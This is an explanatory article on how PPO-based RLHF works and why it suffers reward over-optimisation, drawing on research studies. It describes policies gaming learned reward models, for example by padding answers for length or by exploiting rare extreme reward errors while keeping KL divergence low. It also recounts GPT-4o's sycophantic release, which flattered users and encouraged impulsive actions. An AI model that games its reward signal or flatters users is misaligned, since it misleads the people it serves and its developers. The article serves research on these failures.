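# Reward hacking and training instability in PPO-based RLHF, and whether removing the learned reward model avoids them

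## How RLHF trains a language model with PPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same question and pick the better one. A separate network learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that this network scores highly. The last step usually uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the model. OpenAI built its InstructGPT models this way in 2022 and said it had used the same method for ChatGPT when it released it later that year.

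*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) cites a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues as the main reference for RLHF. In that paper, people chose between short clips of a program learning to play Atari games. Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019. RLHF is now one of several training stages that follow pretraining, and newer stages often reward the model for passing automatic checks instead of for producing responses that a judge prefers.

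RLHF has two well-known problems. Models learn to give answers that score well without being good, and training runs sometimes break down. These problems arise at different points in the pipeline, so this section describes the pipeline first.

### Supervised fine-tuning

A pretrained language model continues the text it is given. When Lambert prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, gambling law and the Gregorian calendar, as a scraped web page might. A model that has gone through the later training stages names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

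Supervised fine-tuning produces most of that difference in format. Developers collect prompts with good answers and continue training the model with the pretraining loss, which measures how well it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). They usually compute this loss only on the answer's tokens. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe fine-tuning GPT-3 for InstructGPT on about 13,000 prompts with demonstration answers, with help from a team of about 40 contractors.

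The fine-tuned model is a *policy*, which in reinforcement learning means a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here an action is a whole response y to a prompt x, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives that response. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model later serves as the *reference policy*, which is used to measure how far the model has moved during training.

RLHF does not rely on demonstrations alone, partly because they are expensive to write. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct answer that a contractor could write out. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better.

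### Comparisons and the reward model

Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgements. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions change, and suggests checking a recent source. The user prefers the second answer, and the dataset stores that choice as a prompt, a winner and a loser. The triple doesn't show whether the user preferred the answer for the name it gave, its caution or its length, so a network has to learn this from many triples.

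Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so any model of their choices has to allow for noise.

The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every response a score r and sets the probability that a person prefers response A to response B at

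P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The predicted chance that A wins depends only on the gap between the scores, which is the log of the odds. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so a score on its own carries no information about quality. Ouyang and colleagues could therefore shift their scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

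This is a strong simplification because it puts every response to a prompt on a single scale and treats all annotators as if they shared it. Liu and colleagues point out that annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring these differences can bias the scores. Lambert considers the model a useful approximation that often works well.

The *reward model* is the network that produces the scores. Developers take a language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and fit it to the comparisons by minimising

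loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

averaged over the data, where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. With the preferred response ahead by 1 the loss is 0.31. With the two level it is 0.69, and with the preferred response behind by 1 it is 1.31. Pairs in the wrong order therefore pull hardest on the network. The loss never quite reaches zero, though, and always falls a little further if the gap widens.

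Reward models overfit quickly. Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs for only one pass over the data, because several passes visibly worsened the loss on held-out comparisons. Even one pass caused overfitting when they shuffled all the pairs together, since the same response then appeared in several separate updates. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt at once. In a cross-validation test, their reward models predicted the choices of labelers who had contributed training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. That is close to the rate at which the labelers agreed with each other. But most of the comparisons involved responses from supervised models, so these figures are weak evidence of how accurately a reward model judges the different responses that a policy may give after long training against it.

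### The objective and its optimum

The simplest use of a reward model would be to train the policy for the highest average score. Liu and colleagues warn that this can make training unstable and let the policy exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Standard RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving away from the reference policy, and the measure of movement is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

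D(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the log of the ratio between each response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If a policy always gave one response, and the reference policy assigned that response probability 0.01, the divergence would be log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

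The objective is then to choose the policy that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · D(π ‖ π_ref),

with prompts drawn from a dataset and responses from the policy itself. The coefficient β (beta) sets the price of movement. A large β holds the policy near its starting point, and a small one lets it chase reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy among responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents a collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

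This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation takes only a few lines. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise equals −β times the policy's average of log( π / (π_ref · e^(r/β)) ). The expression π_ref · e^(r/β) is positive but does not sum to one over all responses, so divide it by its sum, Z(x). That gives a proper probability distribution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

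The objective is now β · log Z(x) − β · D(π ‖ π_opt). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence D is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are equal, so the objective is largest when π equals π_opt. This optimal policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

An example shows how sharply β affects the trained policy. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives A with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.01, and the reward model scores A at 0 and B at 1.

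- At β = 1, the weight of B is 0.01 × e, or 0.027, against 0.99 for A. After rescaling, B has a probability of about 2.7%, and the policy has moved about 0.01 nats.
- At β = 0.1, the weight of B is 0.01 × e^10, or about 220. B now has a probability of about 99.6%, and the policy has moved about 4.6 nats, nearly as far as it could go.

The split is even at a β of about 0.22. The reward gap of 1 means that people would pick B over A 73% of the time. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy turns that moderate preference into near certainty. The objective does not reward matching the spread of human opinion.

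A constant added to every reward for a prompt cancels in this formula, as it did in the Bradley-Terry model. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so a value of β means little without knowing the scale of the rewards. A response with zero probability under the reference policy still has zero probability, whatever its reward.

### The PPO stage

The best policy has a formula, but training is still necessary because the formula includes Z(x), a sum over every possible response, which is infeasible to compute for all but very short text. Ordinary gradient descent on the objective does not work directly either, because generating text means picking discrete tokens, and derivatives cannot pass through that choice. Reinforcement learning gets around this by generating responses, scoring them, and making the better ones more likely.

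In each round, the policy generates a response to each prompt in a batch, and the reward model scores each finished response. The training program then subtracts from the score β times the log ratio between the policy's and the reference policy's probabilities. It can do this token by token because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Another network, the *value network*, predicts how much reward to expect from each point in the response. If the outcome is better than predicted, the update raises the probability of the tokens that led to it, and if it is worse, the update lowers their probability. PPO uses clipping to limit the incentive for large changes in any one update. The next round uses new responses from the changed policy.

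Ouyang and colleagues used batches of 512 responses, split each batch into eight parts for the updates, and set β to 0.02. They trained on 256,000 responses over 500 rounds, using each of about 31,000 prompts roughly eight times. Their β is much smaller than the one in the worked example. If the policy reached the optimum at that setting, a reward gap of 1 between two responses would multiply the odds in favor of the higher-reward one by e^50, or roughly 5 × 10^21. A real run can stop far short of this optimum, so the final policy also depends on the length of training and the size of the updates.

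Four networks take part:

| Network | Where it starts | Does PPO change it? | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The supervised fine-tuned model | Yes | Responses and their probabilities |
| Reference policy | The same model, frozen | No | Probabilities for the KL penalty |
| Reward model | A language model fitted to comparisons | No | One score per finished response |
| Value network | A copy of the reward model, in InstructGPT | Yes | A prediction of the reward still to come |

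The networks can differ in size. InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters, but Ouyang and colleagues paired every policy with a reward model and a value network of 6 billion each. This saved computation, and they had also found that training 175-billion-parameter reward models was less stable.

The procedure can work very well. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. PPO also lowered scores on several standard language tests, but mixing pretraining updates into the PPO stage recovered much of the loss. The InstructGPT models that labelers compared with GPT-3 were trained this way.

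### Two ways to fail

Liu and colleagues distinguish the KL-regularised objective, which defines a target, from PPO, which is a practical method for approximately reaching it. A bad result could therefore come from a poorly chosen target, from PPO failing to get close to it, or from both.

A program learning an Atari game can train on the game's own score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) stresses that an RLHF policy instead trains on an estimate of the true reward, and on responses that may lie outside the data used to fit that estimate. The optimal policy depends exponentially on the estimated reward, so small errors can change it greatly. In the two-response example at β = 0.1, if B is no better than A but the reward model overrates it by 1, the optimal policy still gives B 99.6% of the time. A better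 optimiser would not help, because it would only bring the trained policy closer to that wrong optimum.

PPO training can stall or collapse even if the reward model scores every response correctly. This is because PPO estimates its updates from a limited number of samples, using a value network that is still being trained, and each update changes the distribution from which the next samples come.

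Reward hacking and training instability can both make a model's answers worse, but the reward curve helps distinguish them. If the learned reward keeps rising while people like the answers less, that suggests reward hacking. A collapse in the learned reward suggests a problem with the optimiser. This evidence is not conclusive, because the two failures can interact. InstructGPT's value network began as a copy of the reward model, and an unstable policy may produce responses that the reward model scores very inaccurately. Still, the remedies differ, so an argument for removing the reward model, such as the one behind direct preference optimisation (DPO), has to address each failure separately.

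## How reward over-optimisation is defined and measured

Measuring how far a policy exploits errors in its reward model requires two scores. The *proxy reward* is the score that training maximises, which in RLHF comes from the reward model. The *gold reward* is the true quality that the proxy should track or, because nobody can observe true quality directly, a stand-in for it.

### Hacking, over-optimisation, overfitting and Goodhart's law

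*Over-optimisation* is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward stalls or falls. The term describes the trend in gold reward rather than its level, so an over-optimised policy may still give better answers than it did before training. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that raises the proxy reward without doing what the designers wanted, such as padding an answer because the reward model gives long answers higher scores.

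Formal definitions differ on where reward hacking begins. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a proxy reward *unhackable* if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Almost no proxy meets this definition, because unless one of the two rewards is constant, the proxy has to rank all possible policies exactly as the true reward does. Ranking individual responses correctly is not enough. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and a reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3. A policy that always gives the middle response earns 1 on both scales. If it switches to giving the worst response 60% of the time and the best one 40% of the time, its expected proxy reward rises to 1.2 while its expected true reward falls to 0.8.

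By that standard practically every reward model is hackable, so the standard doesn't help anyone tell whether a particular training run has gone wrong. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) instead compare the trained policy with a base policy. They start from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the base policy, and define reward hacking as when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In RLHF the natural base policy is the reference policy. A run can over-optimise for a long time before its policy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

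Overfitting is a fault in the reward model alone. An overfitted reward model predicts the comparisons it trained on better than new comparisons of the same kind, and a held-out test reveals the gap. But a reward model can pass that test and still be easy to exploit. For example, if every answer in the data has between 50 and 150 words, and longer answers within that range are better, a reward model that learns "longer is better" will do as well on held-out pairs as on training pairs. Policy training then pushes the policy towards 600-word answers, where the rule is false. The held-out test misses this because none of its pairs contain such long answers.

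Goodhart's law is the general principle behind these failures. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) note in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that even overfitting is an instance of it, since the measure is the score on a finite sample and the goal is performance on data outside that sample.

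Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms, which often occur together.

| Type | Mechanism | Example with a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high proxy score also selects for lucky noise | The chosen answers are good, but less good than their scores suggest |
| Extremal | Optimisation reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds | Longer answers are better in the training data, but not at ten times the length |
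| Causal | Changing the proxy does not change the goal, although the two correlate | Informative answers tend to be long, but padding adds no information |
| Adversarial | An agent with other goals exploits the measure | A policy deliberately manipulates the reward model |

Regressional Goodhart is unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is the mildest type because, under ordinary assumptions, it makes gains smaller than predicted but does not turn them into losses.

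### Why independent noise shrinks the gain without reversing it

Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus noise that has nothing to do with the gold reward, and both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that responses with proxy score p then have an average gold reward of

p × V_gold / (V_gold + V_noise),

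where V stands for variance. If the gold reward has variance 1 and the noise 0.25, responses that score 5 are worth 4 on average. If the noise also has variance 1, they are worth 2.5. The fraction is always positive, so a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold reward.

The optimal policy of the KL-regularised objective behaves the same way. It multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(proxy/β), which here equals exp(gold/β) times exp(noise/β). Because the noise is independent of the gold reward, its factor has the same average at every level of gold reward and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The policy therefore gets exactly the same gold reward as it would with a perfect reward model at the same β. The noise moves the policy further from the reference policy for that same gold reward, and makes the predicted reward too high. In this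 model, the proxy and gold gains both grow in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, which is a good reason to plot rewards against that square root.

This result depends on how often the noise takes extreme values. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the errors are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then true quality grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens. Extreme values are much more common in heavy-tailed errors. If the errors' tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true quality, selecting for ever higher proxy scores eventually returns average quality to its starting level. Nearly all the highest scores then come from huge errors, so the selected response is about as good as a random one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang similarly find that when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal,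 proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top-scoring options.

If responses are selected for scoring above a proxy reward threshold, their average quality cannot fall below that of the whole pool as long as the noise in the proxy is independent of quality, even if that noise is heavy-tailed. This is because a better response is always at least as likely to clear the threshold as a worse one.

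To look for heavy tails in practice, Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The scores looked approximately normal, which suggests but does not prove that the errors are light-tailed. They think errors in real reward models are probably not independent of quality. So when gold reward falls in an experiment, the more likely cause is that the reward model systematically misjudges certain kinds of response and training has led the policy to produce them.

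### Measuring the fall with a gold reward model

Having people judge responses at every stage of many training runs would be very expensive, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard instead. They scored pairs of responses with it and always marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They generated 100,000 comparisons this way, held out 10% for testing, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and used the gold model to measure how quality changed.

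They optimised with both PPO, without a KL penalty, and *best-of-n sampling*. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt from the policy and returns the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's weights. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 100 responses, the highest proxy score was 0.90, for a description of a tornado with a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was 0.95, for an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model rated the potholes answer above "A sponge", so it is not a perfect judge either.

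Averages over many prompts follow a much cleaner pattern, in which the gold reward rises, peaks and then falls. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and setting that policy's gold reward to zero, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves:

- Best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b·d)
- PPO: gold reward = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, a determines the early gain and b determines the strength of over-optimisation.

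The PPO curve has slope a − b·ln d − b, so the gain peaks at ln d = a/b − 1, where it equals b·d, and falls to zero at ln d = a/b. Between those points d grows by a factor of e. Because the KL divergence is d², the gain reaches zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, whatever the values of a and b. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at d = a/b, so the ratio is 4.

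As an illustration, take a = 1 and b = 0.4 for PPO. These are round numbers, not fitted values.

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | about 0 |
| 200 | 14.1 | −0.84 |

Between 20 and 148 nats, this policy is over-optimised but still better than it was at the start. Past 148 nats, it is worse than the initial policy, which is reward hacking by the definition in *Correlated Proxies*. The proxy reward keeps rising throughout, so you couldn't identify either point from it alone.

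Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The PPO formula has weaker support. They chose it after trying several alternatives, and it cannot be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

Normal, independent noise cannot make the gold reward fall, so the fall must have another cause. Gao and colleagues think b mostly reflects extremal Goodhart, as the policy leaves the region where the reward model was trained, and a reflects regressional Goodhart. This is a reasonable reading of the curves, but the experiment doesn't isolate the two causes. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart because their models were too weak for it, and they warn that the trends may not hold for models capable of it.

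PPO reached a given gold reward, and over-optimised, at a far higher KL divergence than best-of-n, so a safe KL divergence for one method does not indicate a safe one for the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the methods looked much more alike, although PPO eventually reached a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty to PPO stopped runs earlier but did not improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence.

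### What reward model size and data change

Larger reward models delay the fall. For PPO, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every size of proxy reward model, while b shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. Modest changes in b have large effects. In the illustrative case, cutting b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises the gain there from 1.8 to 3.1.

Training on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Repeating the data helped much less than adding new data. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the held-out loss to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 brought it to 0.655. There was weak evidence that held-out loss determines how prone a reward model is to over-optimisation, so that a small model trained on plenty of data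 would do about as well as a larger one with the same loss trained on less.

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy reward model and found no sign that the larger one was better at finding the reward model's mistakes. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. They tested only two sizes, so this is weak evidence about today's much larger models.

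The fitted curve also suggests that retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons during the run would help. If a and b stay the same and the distances d add up across rounds, splitting a run into k rounds adds b·d·ln k to the final gold reward. Gao and colleagues derived this from the formula but did not test it.

The study's main limitation is that it uses a reward model in place of people. The experiment measures the gap between two reward models, both built on GPT-3, which may share errors that a person would notice. It leaves out another source of error, the gap between what people choose and what they want. The labels also contained no noise, whereas human labelers often disagree.

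### How much gain a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they argue, the attainable gain in gold reward grows as

√min(log M, K).

While K is small, it limits the gain. Once K is larger than log M, moving further from the reference policy adds no gain, and only more data can help. It helps slowly, since a 500-fold increase from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%.

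The formula comes from a simplified model. Imagine a large pool of possible responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool relevant. Whoever picks the M pairs to compare knows neither the rewards nor the prompt, and the reference policy chooses among relevant responses without knowing their rewards. Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy can then gain more than

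σ√( 2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)) ).

The limit in K follows from how much KL divergence is needed to raise the average reward. The reference policy's choices don't depend on reward, so its rewards are draws from the normal distribution. Any policy that raises their average by g must have a KL divergence of at least g²/(2σ²) nats from the reference policy. A policy with a KL divergence of at most K nats can therefore raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K).

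The limit in M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one earns only the average reward in expectation. At best, a policy picks the highest-reward relevant response in the data, which contain at most 2pM relevant responses on average. The highest of N normal draws exceeds the mean by no more than about σ√(2 log N), so extra comparisons bring quickly diminishing returns. The formula takes the smaller of the two limits because both apply. Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a proxy that reach the same rate of growth, so no bound that grows more slowly would hold.

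The proof does not involve a reward model, so within the simplified setting the limit applies equally to a policy that learns from the comparisons directly. But the assumption of independent rewards is strong. It means comparing two responses gives no information about a third, whereas people train reward models hoping they will generalise to new responses.

Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' design with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model from the Llama family supplied the gold scores, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each of 128 test prompts, they sampled 8,192 responses from a fixed policy. They then varied the strength of optimisation and recorded the highest average gold reward for each proxy.

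For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The data are therefore much stronger evidence against growth as fast as √M or M than for √log M over log M. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √log M did. For the two larger proxies, √log M had a small but statistically significant advantage.

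Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also had more prompts, from 2 in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the improvement may come from the greater variety of prompts. The fit also covers only the height of the peak, not the fall after it.

A more serious gap in applying the formula to RLHF is that Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy, which they leave to future work. They tested best-of-n and *policy tilting*, which reweights the sampled responses by exp(proxy/β) to approximate the KL-regularised optimum. Both methods can only choose among the 8,192 responses already sampled from the fixed policy. PPO can learn to produce responses that the initial policy would almost never give, and a reward model is most likely to be wrong about those responses.

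### Longer answers under PPO

Researchers can measure over-optimisation with synthetic gold rewards, but they learn little from them about the mistakes real reward models make. One common mistake concerns length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets: WebGPT (human judgements of long answers to questions), Stack (upvotes on technical questions) and RLCD (automatically generated preferences between chat responses).

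Answers became longer in all three settings. To find out how much of the reward gain came from the added length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into groups of similar length and measured how much the reward had risen within each group. They then ran PPO again with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. Language model judges compared the resulting answers with those of the supervised model that training started from.

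| Dataset | Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | Share of reward gain at similar length | Win rate of normal PPO | Win rate of length-only PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the improvement in reward came from longer answers. On Stack, only about half did, perhaps because the answers were already close to the length limit. On every dataset, training with a learned reward model worked hardly any better than training with a rule about length.

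The reward models seem to be the main source of the bias towards longer answers. In WebGPT, people preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among responses to the same prompt. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data so that length no longer predicted the winner, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. Changes to PPO made answers shorter, but still longer than the supervised model's. Balancing the data worked much better on Stack, where the resulting policy gave shorter answers and the judges preferred them to normal PPO's answers 57% of the time.

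These results are good evidence that a learned reward can rise for shallow reasons, but they don't show that the answers got worse. Longer answers can be more informative, and the judges preferred the PPO-trained models' answers to the supervised model's. The judges may favour length, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, so their verdicts are a poor substitute for a gold reward. But length bias can't fully explain the judges' preferences. On WebGPT, the longest of eight supervised answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while answers from length-only PPO averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training on length must have changed something else about the answers, which Singhal and colleagues suggest may be how descriptive they are.

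### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, attributes the problem to an excessive focus on short-term feedback.

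OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that GPT-4o's reinforcement learning combined several reward signals, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that user ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, its standard evaluations generally looked good, and users in small trials seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results.

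The case shows that this kind of failure can reach a widely used product, and that a developer's other measures may miss it too. Ratings in a short trial are also a proxy, and they appear to have shared the new reward signal's bias. But the case is much weaker evidence of over-optimisation than an experiment would be. OpenAI published no curve of proxy reward against quality, and the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI also calls its explanation an early assessment.

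It is also unclear whether a reward model made any mistake. OpenAI does not state whether it used a learned reward model to convert the ratings into rewards, or whether it used PPO. If users give more thumbs-up ratings to agreeable answers, a reward model that predicted those ratings perfectly would still reward sycophancy. The fault would then lie in the feedback, and a method that learned from the same feedback without a reward model could also learn sycophancy.

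## What the KL penalty and more robust reward models can prevent

A KL penalty and a better reward model both address cases where people would judge a response correctly but the reward model does not, and the policy learns to exploit the difference. The penalty is meant to keep the policy among responses that the reward model can score accurately, while ensembles, constraints and the other repairs are meant to make the reward itself harder to exploit. Neither approach can correct human feedback that favours the wrong responses.

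### The penalty acts like early stopping

Gao and colleagues trained most of their PPO policies without a KL penalty but varied the penalty in one experiment, where the policy and the proxy reward model each had 1.2 billion parameters. Without a penalty, the KL divergence from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, but with larger penalties it levelled off.

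At any given KL divergence, though, the gold reward was about the same regardless of the penalty. A run with a penalty followed the same curve as a run without one but stopped earlier along it, so Gao and colleagues compare the effect to early stopping. This can still be useful, since a run that stops near the peak avoids the decline after it. But the developer has to choose a β that stops the run there, and the proxy reward doesn't show where the peak is.

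The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but not the gold reward, so the gap between the two widened. This makes sense because the penalised objective favours the changes that gain the most proxy reward per nat of KL divergence, and exploiting an error in the reward model can gain a lot of proxy reward with very little divergence.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default settings for PPO. They also point out that PPO's limit on each update indirectly slows the drift from the initial policy. This indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and they don't know why. So the experiment is good evidence that a KL penalty doesn't automatically improve the trade-off, but a penalty might still improve it with other hyperparameters.

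### A small KL divergence can hide a large change

The KL divergence averages the log ratio over the policy's responses, so even a huge change in a response's probability adds little if the policy rarely gives that response. Suppose training moves 1% of the policy's probability to a response that the reference policy gives one time in a million. That response is now 10,000 times as likely, a log ratio of 9.2, but it contributes only 1% of that, or 0.092 nats. Every other response becomes 1% less likely, which subtracts 0.010 nats and leaves a total of about 0.08 nats.

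If the reward model scores this response 1,000 and every other response 0, the expected proxy reward rises by 10. With β at 0.1, the KL penalty for the shift is 0.008.

For comparison, if rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 takes a KL divergence of at least 50 nats. The rewards in the one-in-a-million example also have a standard deviation of 1. The KL divergence needed differs so much because that example has a single enormous reward to exploit, while a normal distribution has almost no extreme values. Some other measures of distance are far larger for the shift in that example. The chi-squared divergence, for instance, would be about 100.

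KL divergence can also be large for harmless reasons. Gao and colleagues note that some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward. But a small, well-targeted change could substantially alter the policy's behaviour while keeping KL divergence low. A limit on KL divergence therefore restricts the average log ratio without restricting the harm.

### What heavy-tailed errors would allow

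Kwa and colleagues generalise the one-in-a-million example. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean, there are policies with arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

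The proof constructs such a policy by raising the probability of scoring above a high threshold t to c/t, without changing the relative probabilities of the responses on either side. Responses above the threshold score more than t, so the average reward rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the log of the factor by which the probability of those responses increased. With a heavy tail, that log grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

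The table shows this calculation for c = 10, first with a heavy tail and then with an exponential tail, which is barely too light for the theorem to apply.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL cost if the old probability was t^(−3) | KL cost if the old probability was e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 10.0 nats |

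In every row, the average reward rises by about 10 or more. Aiming for rarer and more extreme scores reduces the KL divergence needed for this gain with the heavy tail, but not with the exponential tail.

The theorem applies to language models because generating text only appends tokens and the reward depends only on the finished text. It does not require errors to be independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true quality is light-tailed, a policy's gain in quality must shrink to zero as its KL divergence from the reference policy does. If the heavy tail comes from errors, a policy could therefore have an enormous proxy reward and almost no KL divergence, yet give answers no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*.

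The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that PPO would find one. Kwa and colleagues think the proxy reward and the KL divergence would more likely both grow during training, in which case quality might also improve. They are more worried about runs that adjust β to hold the KL divergence at a target. With the divergence fixed, a policy can still raise its proxy reward by making its exploits more extreme instead of more frequent.

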